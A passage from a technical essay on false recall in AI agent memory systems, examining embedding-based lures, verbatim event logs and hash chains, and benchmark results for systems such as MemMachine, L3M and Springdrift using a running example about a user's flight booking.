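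A slightly different condition does work for cosine search, namely that the lure points in exactly the same direction as a weighted average of the stored items. The lure's score is then the average's score divided by the average's length. Since that length is at most 1, a lure with a positive score scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring stored item. The claim about TAP and the hotel meets this condition, so it passes at any threshold that admits both records. Real lures rarely meet it exactly, so we have to measure how often a threshold separates them from stored items.

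### The word-list test

The measurement comes from a psychology experiment, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott test, in which people study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" and later say whether certain words were on it. Many remember "sleep", a related word, called the lure, that was not on the list. Ray Barman and colleagues took 24 published lists, each with 15 words and one lure, and turned the words into embeddings with BGE-large. They set a similarity threshold that no unrelated word passed, then counted the lures that passed it. Of the 24 lures, 14 did, a rate of 0.583, compared with the rate of about 0.55 that they give for people.

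The closeness of the two rates means little. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) cite a human rate of 70 per cent for a different collection of lists. The model's rate also depends on the threshold, and Ray Barman and colleagues call their rule for choosing it a convention. Their better evidence is that lures passed more often than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds. But they ran single words through a model meant for sentences, and they acknowledge that another encoder might give different rates.

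Both papers report a false-alarm rate of 0.583 for the same lists and embedding model, but the threshold is 0.82 in the earlier paper and 0.864 in the later one. Neither paper explains the difference, though the scoring rule may have changed. The later paper compares each word with the average of its list. In the earlier paper, studied words score 1.000, which would happen if the test compared each word with its closest match on the list, since a studied word's closest match is itself. The 0.864 threshold also doesn't fit the later paper's description of its search, which used steps of 0.01. The earlier paper's table gives a false-alarm rate of 0.583 for each of the four lists it shows. A single list cannot have that rate, because testing one lure in five runs can only give multiples of 0.2. The table seems to repeat the overall rate in every row.

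A more serious problem is the link between the test and the theorem. Ray Barman and colleagues report that $\delta$ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures. If that held at the threshold they used, all 24 should have passed, but ten did not. For those ten, either $\delta$ was larger than the margin or some of the studied words also failed.

The earlier paper's figures support the same conclusion. It gives lure similarities between 0.819 and 0.835 for the four lists it prints. If these are similarities to the closest studied word, no weighted average of studied words can lie within 1 − 0.835 = 0.165 of the lure. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so at a threshold of 0.864 the margin is at most 0.136, which would be too small to reach the lure. A lower threshold would allow a wider margin but would also accept more unrelated words. The 58 per cent is therefore best read as a measured property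 of one embedding model on one kind of material, rather than a result the theorem explains.

### Five systems, five results

Ray Barman and colleagues ran the same lists through five kinds of memory.

| System | What decides whether a word was on the list | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database with BGE-large | Similarity to the list's average vector | 58.3% |
| Graph memory with MiniLM, a smaller embedding model | Similarity to the list's average vector | 20.8% |
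| Keyword search with BM25 | Shared words | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with facts in its context window | The model answers yes or no | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B relying on knowledge in its weights | The model answers yes or no | 0% |

The rows of the table differ less than they appear to. The graph memory links similar items and normally searches by following those links, but the word-list test scored it by similarity alone. The drop from 58 to 21 per cent (14 lures to 5) therefore seems to come from the embedding model and its own threshold of 0.82, and doesn't show that graphs help. For both versions of Qwen, the researchers put the word list in the prompt and asked whether the word was in it. The model could read the list, so the last row doesn't test memory in the weights.

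The zero for keyword search is unsurprising, because "sleep" shares no word with "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". Ray Barman and colleagues argue that avoiding false recall this way makes search less useful, and they point out that keyword search agreed with cosine search on only 15.5 per cent of queries. But agreement with cosine search is a poor measure of usefulness, because the two searches can return different records that both answer the question, and when only one record is right, keyword search may be the one that found it. The paper's table of remedies nevertheless lists the 15.5 per cent under "accuracy". A fair comparison would use questions with known answers, such as Dana's travel date, and count how often each search found the right record.

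In both Qwen rows, the model correctly rejects every lure. Ray Barman and colleagues argue that the weakness is still there, because the lures sit among the studied words in the model's hidden states, and that the model overrides it by checking the list. They therefore distinguish a geometric level, where they say every system is vulnerable, from a behavioural level, where some systems still answer correctly. The behavioural level matters most to someone using an agent, but the geometric weakness may lead to false recall when the agent can't check the original text.

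The researchers declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs, which hosts their code, so independent replication would be especially welcome. There seem to be few published responses. A review in a personal knowledge base, *Ingest* (2026), notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed and considers its claims broader than its experiments. It adds that the paper's graph memory is much simpler than the dated graphs of facts in some agent products. The closest independent experiments are two studies that give language models the word-list test, but neither repeats the vector-database result.

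### Models that read the list for themselves

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words drawn from eight themes. De Langis and colleagues gave six open models 12 lists at once, asked them 168 questions about single words, and repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly said that a word had been on a list.

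| Model | Lures | Other unstudied words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0% | 0% |

Larger models do much better within each family (B stands for billions of parameters). The smallest Qwen model accepted lures and unrelated words about equally often, so it had a general bias toward answering yes. Gemma 9B and Llama 8B rejected every unrelated word but still accepted some lures. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other unstudied words, but its lure rate is based on only eight lures, one for each theme. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and both rejected every lure.

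These results support Ray Barman and colleagues' finding that a model given the original list can usually reject a lure. They also show that having the list does not always prevent errors, since Qwen2.5-7B scored zero with one short list at a time while some models of similar size made errors with 12 lists together. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Models find false items harder to reject when they recombine parts of true ones. Suppose Dana had flown to Porto with TAP and to Lisbon with Lufthansa, and someone asks whether she flew to Lisbon with TAP. Both names are in the records, but no record pairs them. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 facts of the form "The person is in the location" and asked about true and recombined pairs. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 91.5 per cent when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one.

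A larger version of the test used 980 made-up object and location pairs, with some names appearing once and others up to 20 times. GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all the true pairs, however often the names appeared. Its false alarm rate on recombined pairs rose from 16.9 per cent for names that appeared once to 52.5 per cent for names that appeared 20 times. The made-up names had no meanings to confuse, so overlap between facts alone seems enough to cause these errors.

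The figure for the top level needs caution, though, because it is unclear where the false pairs came from. The paper describes 400 studied pairs at that level, which is every pair that its 20 objects and 20 locations can form. The model also answered all the questions in one growing conversation, and its false alarm rate across all levels rose from 12.7 per cent in the first 280 questions to 64.9 per cent at the end. An agent that reads exact records in a long, crowded context can therefore still confirm something the records don't support.

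### From a match to an answer

This doesn't yet show that a vector database makes an agent state a falsehood. A search of Dana's store can return only records 1 to 4, so it can't return "Dana chose TAP", which was never stored. In the word-list test, the researchers supplied the word "sleep" and checked whether it scored high enough to count as familiar. Psychologists call this recognition, as opposed to recall, where a person produces the word unprompted.

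Ray Barman and colleagues nevertheless write that the result "applies directly" to working systems that retrieve documents for a model, and predict that these systems will return false positives for related queries about as often as true ones. This goes beyond the proof, and they concede that placing related items near each other is not enough to make a lure inseparable from them. To get from a high score to a false answer, the argument must also assume that some later step treats the score as evidence that the event happened.

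Some designs include such a step. An agent might answer when its best match scores above a threshold and abstain otherwise. In Dana's toy example, her question about the airline scored 0.96 against the TAP suggestion, so a threshold of 0.85 would let the agent answer even though she never chose an airline. A system might also use similarity to avoid storing duplicates. If Dana then wrote "Yes, book TAP on the 16th", the system could discard her message as a near copy of the assistant's suggestion and lose the only record that proved her choice.

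In most agents, though, the model reads the retrieved text before it answers. If record 3 includes its speaker, the model can tell that the assistant wrote it and that Dana never replied. It can still answer wrongly if it misreads the text or if the text omits the outcome, as in the earlier test where agents carried out ignored proposals. A near match therefore sometimes leads to a false answer, but how often depends on the model and on what the system stores with the text, not only on the geometry of the embeddings.

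### The exits that the theorem leaves open

Ray Barman and colleagues list three ways a system can eliminate both forgetting through competition and the acceptance of lures. It can stop searching by continuous closeness of meaning, add an exact record or an external symbolic verifier, or let the number of dimensions that carry meaning grow without limit.

Keyword search is their example of the first exit. They did not survey hybrid search, which combines keyword and dense retrieval. They argue that a hybrid only switches between a part that confuses neighbours and a part that cannot generalise, so it reduces errors without eliminating them. They may be right, but a large reduction with little overhead would still be useful to a designer, and their tests measure neither the reduction nor the overhead. In their earlier paper, they were more open to the idea and allowed that metadata, source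 labels or explicit verification might reduce such errors while keeping much of the benefit of search by meaning. Even their keyword system was not purely lexical, since it used Qwen2.5-7B to rate its top 50 results for relevance.

The third exit is mostly theoretical, and it may not work for lures at all. The proof holds in any number of dimensions, so adding dimensions helps only if it moves lures away from the averages of stored items. Longer vectors alone don't do this. BGE-large produces 1,024 numbers per text, but the researchers estimate that nearby texts vary in only about 10 to 15 independent directions.

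They padded the vectors with zeros to 4,096 dimensions, which cannot change the cosine between any two texts. The paper's text accordingly describes its measure of forgetting as unchanged at about 0.31, but its table shows a drop from 0.831 to 0.308. The drop probably occurred because the test's artificial noise was spread over the added dimensions, where it did less harm. They also forced 500 stored vectors to be at right angles to each other, so that none resembled any other. This removed the interference, but it also removed the similarities that nearest-neighbour search depends on, and the search's accuracy fell to zero.

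The second way out is the most practical because it lets the system keep its search by meaning. Ray Barman and colleagues warn that such workarounds replace gradual decline with sudden failure. As evidence, they report that Qwen2.5-7B, reading facts in its context window, answered almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing facts and almost never correctly with 200 or more. Their fitted curve falls more gradually, from about 89 per cent accuracy at 50 competing facts to 65 per cent at 100 and 8 per cent at 200.

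The failure comes from having a small model read a long prompt. A program that compares strings can check whether "sleep" is on a list of any length without error. Dana's question is harder, because a program can look up her choice only if the store marks which messages count as choices.

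## Exact records and what they guarantee

To tell whether Dana chose an airline, an assistant has to know who wrote each message and when. An exact record therefore needs five fields, shown here with the values from record 3.

| Field | Record 3 | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "TAP has a direct flight that morning. Shall I book it?" | Turning a question or a guess into a fact |
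| Speaker | Assistant | Crediting the suggestion to Dana |
| Time | 9 March, 10:42 | Giving an old fact as the current one |
| Source | Chat with Dana, second session | Mixing up people or conversations |
| Identifier | 3 | Losing the link between a note and the message behind it |

The identifier matters once an agent stores notes as well as messages. If the note "Dana has a TAP flight on offer" includes the identifier 3, a program or a person can open the original message and see that Dana had not yet replied.

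### Verbatim, append-only, tamper-evident and true

These four properties are easy to confuse, and a store can have some without the others.

| Property | Meaning | How a store can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The text is exactly what the speaker wrote | A model rewrites record 1 as "Dana flies on the 14th" |
| Append-only | New entries go at the end, and old ones stay as they are | The system replaces the 14th with the 16th |
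| Tamper-evident | A check exposes any later change | Someone with access to the files edits record 3 unnoticed |
| True | The content matches the world | Dana types "16th" but means the 17th |

Verbatim text matters most for Dana's question. If a model has dropped "probably" from record 1, an append-only store preserves that error, and a tamper-evident store proves only that nobody has changed the record since. Tamper evidence matters more when someone has a reason to alter the records, such as an attacker or a company facing a complaint.

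### How an event log works

An event log is an append-only list of what happened, in order. The system doesn't keep an editable entry for Dana's travel date. It works out the date by starting from an empty state and applying every event in turn, which programmers call replaying the log:

$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the $n$th event, $S_n$ is the state after it, and $f$ is the rule for updating the state. Dana's first four records give these states.

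| After record | Travel date | Airline offered | Airline chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March, tentative | None | None |
| 2 | 16 March | None | None |
| 3 | 16 March | TAP | None |
| 4 | 16 March | TAP | None |

The system also appends corrections to the end of the log. If Dana writes on 13 March that she meant the 17th, the next replay ends with the 17th, but the 16th stays in the log. The assistant can also recover the information it had on 5 March by stopping the replay early, which is impossible with a store that overwrites old values. However, keeping old entries makes it harder to honour requests to delete personal data.

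The hard part is implementing $f$. In accounting software, events arrive with fields such as an amount and an account number, but Dana's events arrive as sentences, so $f$ has to turn "now on the 16th" into a date. If a language model does this, it can make the same mistakes as any extracting model. But because the log keeps the original sentences, a developer can correct these mistakes by fixing $f$ and replaying all the events.

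### A hash chain on three of Dana's records

Append-only is a rule that software follows, and someone with direct access to the files can break it. A hash chain makes the break detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, and each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

To show how this works, a toy function adds up the record's letters (A = 1 to Z = 26) and its digits at face value, adds three times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits of the total. The final column shows what happens if someone deletes "probably" from record 1.

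| Record | Sum of its text | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 3 × 0 + 368 = 368 | 368 | 277 |
| 2 | 343 | 3 × 368 + 343 = 1,447 | 447 | 174 |
| 3 | 459 | 3 × 447 + 459 = 1,800 | 800 | 981 |

One deleted word changes all three hashes, so anyone who kept the number 800 can tell that the history is different.

The toy function is easy to fool because many sentences have the same sum. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same hash. Even so, someone who controls the whole store can edit record 1 and recompute every hash after it. To detect such a change, Dana needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach, such as on her phone. With that copy, she could also detect whether someone had removed records from the end.

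A chain protects only what goes into the hash. The toy version hashes only the text. If the speaker of record 3 is changed from the assistant to Dana, the hash stays at 800, even though the log now shows Dana proposing TAP. A useful chain covers all five fields. It also has to start before any model rewrites the text, or it will protect the rewritten version instead of the original.

### Agents that run on a log

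Some recent agents use an event log as their main record. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system of this kind. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the person or component responsible, a time, and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there is one. The system replays these events to build a graph of objects and their relations. Parts of the agent react to changes in the graph and add new events.

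Language models complicate replay because they can give different responses to the same prompt. ActiveGraph therefore logs every model response with a hash of the full request, and a replay reuses the logged response instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, ActiveGraph also reruns the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log.

In Nakajima's demonstration, the agent researches three companies for an investor. The run produces 671 events, including 103 model calls. Each claim in the resulting memos links to its evidence and to the model call that wrote it. A developer can branch a run at any event, change something and compare the outcomes. If Dana's assistant had stored "Dana chose TAP", its developer could find the call that wrote the note, branch the run there and test a different instruction.

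A replay reproduces a model's mistakes, and Nakajima claims no gain in accuracy. The paper's event fields don't include a hash of the previous event, so the events don't form a chain that would expose tampering.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) keeps each agent's log in Git, a version-control system in which every saved version includes a hash of the one before. Only the surrounding program writes to the log. The agent's Git access doesn't extend to any agent's log, including its own, so a model that has gone wrong cannot use that access to alter its record.

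In L3M, the model reads a view that the program computes from the log. In long conversations, that view can contain summaries in place of older messages. A summary could omit the word "probably", though the original message in the log would still contain it. If Dana rewound the conversation to 3 March, the program would add a marker to the log and leave record 2 out of the view, without erasing it from the log.

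L3M logs an action before carrying it out and logs the result afterwards. A crash between the two can leave a request with no recorded outcome. If that happened while the assistant was booking Dana's flight, it should say that it sent the request but doesn't know whether the booking went through. Eisenach and colleagues prove several properties of the program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but they don't measure whether agents recall things more accurately.

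*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) shows that a log can be append-only without being verbatim. The agent it describes has ten append-only stores. After each round of work, a language model writes a reflection on what went well or badly, then turns it into structured entries. These entries never change, but they are a model's account of events. An investigator can compare them with a separate log of model calls, tool use and safety decisions.

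The way Springdrift resolves conflicts could also bring back a superseded fact. When several facts share a label, it keeps the one with the higher confidence, and confidence halves every 30 days by default. Suppose a model stored the 14th on 3 March with a confidence of 0.9 and the 16th on 9 March with 0.7. By 12 March, they would have fallen to

$$0.9 \times 2^{-9/30} = 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 2^{-3/30} = 0.65$$

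The agent would keep the 14th under this rule. The log would still contain both dates, so a person could find the mistake, but the agent might not check. By default, Springdrift also loads only the last 30 days of entries into its search index at startup, so the agent's usual memory tools can miss an older record that is still intact on disk.

Brady also keeps the stores in Git, with periodic saves and an optional remote copy. An edit made between saves could go unnoticed. The evidence for the whole design comes from one agent that served one operator for 23 days, and Brady presents it as an illustration.

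### MemMachine keeps the conversation and searches it

*MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to ordinary chat memory. The system stores each message as an "episode" with its producer, time and session. It then splits episodes into sentences and makes an embedding for each sentence, linked to the full message. When a sentence matches a question, the system fetches the whole message, the one before it and the two after it.

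This works well for Dana's question because a match on record 3 would also return record 4, where she asks about hotels without responding to the offer. But if she had accepted four messages later, the acceptance would fall outside this window, and the assistant might wrongly tell her that she never chose.

The system also keeps a profile of each user, which a language model extracts from the conversation and updates when new information conflicts with it. The profile can contain extraction errors, but the original messages remain available to check it against.

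Wang and colleagues noticed that searches favoured the assistant's messages over the user's. Assistant messages tend to be longer, so they have more sentences that can match. Adding "user:" to the start of each query raised the score from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent on LongMemEval-S, a version of LongMemEval with about 115,000 tokens of history per question. The score on facts a user stated in a single session fell from 98.6 to 95.7 per cent.

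With later changes, MemMachine reached 93.0 per cent on LongMemEval-S. It also scored 91.7 per cent on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. The LoCoMo score leaves out the 446 questions that have no answer in the conversation, which are the most direct test of false recall. Wang and colleagues describe leaving them out as standard practice. The LongMemEval-S results have no separate score for abstention either. Wang and the six co-authors all work for MemVerge, the company that makes MemMachine.

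### The same pipeline with two kinds of memory

MemMachine differs from systems such as Mem0 in so many ways that comparing their scores cannot show how much exact text helps. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) isolates that effect by building one pipeline and changing only what it stores.

One version stored the conversation verbatim in overlapping chunks of 512 characters. The other used GPT-4o mini to extract facts, decisions, events and similar items, each with a short supporting quotation, its speaker's role and its position in the conversation. Both versions used the same search and reranker, which passed the best 15 items to GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and agreed with human judgements on 95 of 100 sampled questions. The result went against the extraction system, which An had designed earlier.

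| What the system stored | LoCoMo, 699 questions | LongMemEval-S, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Verbatim chunks, with a simpler search | 27.6% | 64.2% |

The LoCoMo figures cover questions that combine several facts, ask about time or need some outside knowledge. On another 841 questions about single facts, the gap was wider, at 82.6 against 49.3 per cent. On LongMemEval-S, among questions that had an answer, the gap was smallest for those about changed facts, such as Dana's new travel date. Chunks scored 77.8 per cent on these and extracted facts 69.4, but with only 72 questions the difference could be due to chance.

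An tested several other explanations for the gap of 15.9 points on LoCoMo.

| Change | Gap on LoCoMo, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between chunks | 14.7 |
| Give extracted facts about as much space in the prompt | 14.7 |
| Use dense retrieval alone | 14.3 |
| Extract once per session instead of every 40 turns | 14.7 |
| Use a Claude model to extract and answer | 20.7 |

Linking the chunks in a graph didn't help, so the graph attached to the extracted facts doesn't explain the result either. The size of the stored items did matter. Single verbatim sentences scored 6.6 points below chunks that took up the same space in the prompt, which accounts for part of the 16.3-point gap in that batch. An attributes most of the rest to wording lost in extraction.

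An examined questions that were answered correctly from chunks but not from extracted facts, and found 58 where the answer appeared word for word in a single message. In 17 of them, the answer was missing from every extracted item. In another 23, it survived only in a field that copied the surrounding text. One of these answers was that a speaker named Caroline was single, which the extractor had never written down as a fact.

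An also deleted random words from the chunks, and accuracy fell to 9.0 per cent when only a fifth of the text remained. This is weaker evidence about extraction, because deleting random words damages grammar as well as removing information.

The simpler search in the last row of the results table used verbatim chunks of the same size, but it did no better than extracted facts on LoCoMo. Almost all of its shortfall against the main pipeline came from questions about time, where it scored 14.0 per cent and the main pipeline scored 50.2. The main pipeline gives the model the session date of each item, which probably explains much of the difference. Verbatim text may therefore be much less useful without its other fields, such as the date.

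### When extraction wins

Extraction did much better than searching chunks in one of An's tests. The test used 50 invented conversations containing planted facts, and each fact was stated in one message that fitted one of the extractor's categories. The questions required the model to combine two or three of these facts. The model passed 81.0 per cent of the time with extracted facts, about 25 per cent with the chunk pipelines and 55.5 per cent with the simpler search over chunks.

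The test favours extraction by design, because each fact arrives ready to store. An draws no conclusion from it about which design is better, since two ways of searching the same kind of chunks gave very different results. The test does suggest that extraction could work well for text like a booking confirmation with a flight number and date, which resembles the planted facts more than Dana's "I'll probably fly" does.

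Storing extracted facts alongside the original text did not detectably reduce accuracy, so An recommends adding the facts instead of replacing the text. According to An, Zep keeps the raw conversation beneath its graph of facts, and Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory, stores conversation histories as searchable files. Wang and colleagues describe a different approach at Mastra, where two background agents compress the history into a dated log that stays in the context window. Zep still lost attributions in Kwon's tests, because keeping the original doesn't help if the model never reads it.

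### Exact text can lead to more false answers

On LoCoMo's 446 unanswerable questions, An's chunk pipeline correctly declined to answer 6.5 per cent of the time and gave about 417 unsupported answers. The extraction pipeline declined 15.0 per cent of the time and gave about 379. According to An, verbatim search finds a passage related to the question and the model treats it as the answer, while the extraction pipeline's sparser store more often returns nothing usable. Dana's question could go wrong in the same way, because record 3 contains both an airline and the words "book it".

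A store can therefore score better on ordinary questions and still produce more false recall. An's accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so we can't tell from them which store produced fewer false memories overall. Still, both stores did very badly when the right response was to abstain.

Exact text may not be the main cause. Chunks and extracted facts scored almost the same on the 30 abstention questions in LongMemEval-S, at 46.7 and 43.3 per cent. The simpler search also used verbatim chunks but correctly declined 70.0 per cent of the time. It passed fewer passages to the model, and the main pipeline's prompt included a rule that discouraged refusals. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current models may behave differently.

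An tried three ways to make the chunk pipeline abstain more often, with GPT-4o mini answering.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 10.8% | 44.6% |
| Decline if the best search score is low | 55.6–65.5% | 25.3–17.9% |
| Ask the model whether the evidence contains the answer | About 59% | 25.6% |
| Answer, then ask whether the evidence supports it | 58.1% | 22.3% |

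Each method stopped many false answers but also blocked many correct ones. Storing extracted facts beside the chunks helped only a little. In a separate run, the system declined to answer 7.0 per cent of the unanswerable questions when it used the combined store, 4.7 per cent when it used chunks alone and 10.3 per cent when it used extracted facts alone.

### Searching for something that never happened

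"Which airline did I choose?" is hard for a search engine to answer when the user never accepted one, because a search that returns the five closest records can't rule out an acceptance in the others. A replay goes through every event, so it can establish that there was no acceptance.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a similar problem with unfinished work. An agent managed a purchasing project of 10 or 15 steps over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished work again. An attempt succeeded if the agent did each requested step once, when it was allowed, repeated a step only if told to, and did nothing else. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-235B, without extra reasoning before each reply, over 128 attempts per cell.

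| What the agent had | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar past exchanges and the last two | 0% | 2% |
| Mem0's notes and the last two exchanges | 0% | 0% |
| Full transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Full transcript and Mem0's notes | 43% | 45% |
| Full transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% | 59% |
| Full transcript and five similar past exchanges | 67% | 71% |
| Full transcript and an instruction based on the current state | 84% | 87% |
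| The same, with a program that blocks wrong actions | 98% | 98% |

The agent also had the original project plan in every case. With retrieval as its only other long-term record, it completed at most two of the 128 projects in any cell. One mistake in 44 turns fails the whole attempt. The main problem was missed steps, which averaged between one and three per attempt. The similar past exchanges that the agent retrieved didn't reliably show which work was finished and which still had to be done.

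Once the agent also had the full transcript, verbatim exchanges roughly halved the number of times it repeated finished work, while Mem0's notes made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues found that when the agent repeated a step with verbatim recall, the retrieved text never contained the original receipt for that step. With Mem0, the notes often named the step and its receipt number, but the agent repeated it anyway. At least with this model, the agent seems to have given its own earlier receipt more weight than a restatement of the same fact.

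The last two rows come closest to an event log, because a program tracks each step's status and marks it done only when a valid receipt arrives. But with the checklist, the agent could see that a step was done and still repeat it, so an accurate record wasn't enough by itself. Extra reasoning considerably raised success with the full transcript alone, to 80 and 63 per cent.

In Dana's case, a program could replay the log, find the TAP offer and check whether any later event records that she accepted it. The result covers only what is in the log. If she had accepted the flight by phone, the assistant could truthfully tell her only that it had no record of her choice.

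## Finding the right record and leaving out the wrong ones

Record 3 can stop the assistant from telling Dana that she chose TAP, but only if the search returns it, and searches often miss relevant facts. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most memory systems answered almost perfectly when asked directly for a fact, such as a tree-nut allergy. When a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the answering model in only 0.8 to 5.6 per cent of runs with the embedding model MiniLM, and in 2.4 to 12.0 per cent with a larger one. One system recalled the allergy when asked, but then recommended macarons, which contain almonds.

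A search can also return records that only look relevant. Exact storage does not prevent this, because dense retrieval can still score a lure as highly as the true records it resembles. Each stage between the question and the context window can reduce either missed records or irrelevant ones, but usually risks increasing the other.

### Filtering by person, time and source

A metadata filter removes records by fields such as speaker or date, so a record about the wrong person cannot get through just because its wording resembles the question. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a user had visited a museum with a friend "two months ago". The strongest keyword match contained both "museum" and "friend" but came from the wrong period, and a date filter helped to rule it out. The agent chose the dates itself, so if it had misread "two months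 ago", the filter could have removed the right record.

A filter also depends on accurate and complete fields. The system in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) copies speakers and times from the source and leaves missing fields empty, so a model never guesses them. This keeps false labels out, but a strict filter will skip every record with an empty field unless the designer makes an exception.

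The obvious filter for Dana's question about the airline keeps only messages she wrote. It would remove record 3, in which the assistant suggested TAP, so the model could not mistake that offer for her choice. But the assistant could then no longer tell her that it had made the suggestion. If she had replied "Yes, book it", the filter would return her acceptance without the message that named the airline. It would be safer to search her messages for an acceptance and then fetch the messages around it.

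Designers also have to decide what the system does when no record matches. *AMU* (2026) filters on structured fields before its vector search and falls back to the whole store if the filter leaves no candidates. This helps when a label is wrong, but it does harm when the store has nothing on the person in question, because the system then searches everyone else's records for an answer.

### Combining keyword and dense search

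BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which *APDMem* (2026) uses and credits to a 2009 paper by Cormack and colleagues, combines the two searches by rank:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_j \frac{1}{k + r_j(d)}$$

Here $r_j(d)$ is the position of record $d$ in list $j$, and $k$ is a constant, often 60, that keeps first place from counting too much. Suppose Dana asks, "When is my Lisbon flight?" Keyword search ranks record 2 first because it contains both "Lisbon" and "flight". Records 1 and 3 each contain one of those words, and record 1 ranks second because it is shorter. Suppose dense retrieval ranks the TAP offer first.

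| Record | Keyword rank | Dense rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (now the 16th) | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 | 0.0325 |
| 3 (TAP offer) | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.0323 |
| 1 (probably the 14th) | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.0320 |
| 4 (hotel request) | None | 4 | 1/64 | 0.0156 |

Record 2 scores highest, but the superseded record 1 scores less than 2 per cent lower, and nothing in the formula marks record 1 as out of date.

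Ranks also don't show how well a record matches the query. A record that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or 0.0328, even if the store contains nothing useful. A system that should abstain when the evidence is weak therefore needs the original search scores or a separate relevance score. Fusion doesn't keep lures out either, because anything that dense retrieval ranks highly still gets points.

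The measured benefits of fusion are modest. On 100 questions in *MEMTIER* (2026), 36 per cent of answers were correct with BM25, 38 per cent with dense retrieval and 39 per cent with fusion. On questions about changed facts, accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent with BM25 to 37.5 per cent with fusion, though with so few questions this may reflect only a handful of answers. *AgentIR* (2026) instead found that reciprocal rank fusion was the best of its methods for changed facts on LongMemEval. BM25 was best for questions about time, and dense retrieval was best for questions about what the assistant had said.

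The choice of search method matters less when a strong model controls the search. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.2 per cent of LongMemEval questions correctly with both kinds of search and 94.0 per cent with embeddings alone. With plain text matching and no ranking, they scored 93.6 per cent.

### When many records share a name

Many benchmarks are easy for keyword search because the right record is often the only one containing the name in the question. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) removes this advantage by giving each of 32 invented names up to 16 records, all containing the name, only one of which answers a given question. BM25 then ranks the records at random, so with $K$ records it puts the right one first in $1/K$ of cases, or 6.25 per cent when $K$ is 16. Any improvement on that rate must come from the vectors.

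Deng tested three kinds of vector at equal weight with BM25. The simplest, a hash trigram, counts three-letter sequences and needs no trained model. It helped only on questions about services and tools, whose answers come from a short list of fixed names such as "git" or "docker", but its gain on tools with 8 or 16 records per name became unreliable when Deng varied the wording of the records. MiniLM helped on all five kinds of question once four or more records shared a name. BGE-large, a larger model, also helped on all five and beat MiniLM by 8 to 14 percentage points on questions about projects.

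Deng reports that BGE-large did worse than MiniLM on tools and technical facts. But in one of the paper's comparisons, with 16 records per name, BGE-large gained 5.7 points on tools and MiniLM gained 4.3.

These gains look small compared with the number of errors that remain. With 16 records, BGE-large's best result was a gain of 13.7 points, on preferences. This raised accuracy from the expected 6.25 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the wrong record still came first about four times in five.

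It is also unclear what the vector search matched on. In the template that Deng describes, every record reads "[name] uses [answer] for [purpose]", and the question asks what the person uses for that purpose. All 16 records fit that question equally well. The trial counts (512 for 32 names) suggest that each record served in turn as the right answer, so any search would score exactly 1/16 if the question's wording never changed. The questions he used must therefore have contained some further clue. The test shows that vector search can pick up a clue that BM25 misses, but it doesn't show that vector search can identify the correct record among several that conflict.

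Deng's results on existing benchmarks are easier to interpret. On LongMemEval, vectors raised the share of questions with the right session in first place by 24 to 32 percentage points when question and answer shared few words, but made no reliable difference when they shared many. On LoCoMo, adding MiniLM at equal weight lowered first-place accuracy on the adversarial questions by 8.7 points, mostly by pushing good keyword matches down the list. BGE-large gave an overall gain of about 3 points. Choosing the best weight for each LoCoMo question would have raised accuracy from 53.9 to 65.7 per cent, but none of the signals Deng tried predicted that weight in advance.

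Vectors mainly help when people reword things. If Dana had sent 16 messages about Lisbon, their dates and speakers would help more than a larger embedding model in finding the right one.

### Reranking the candidates

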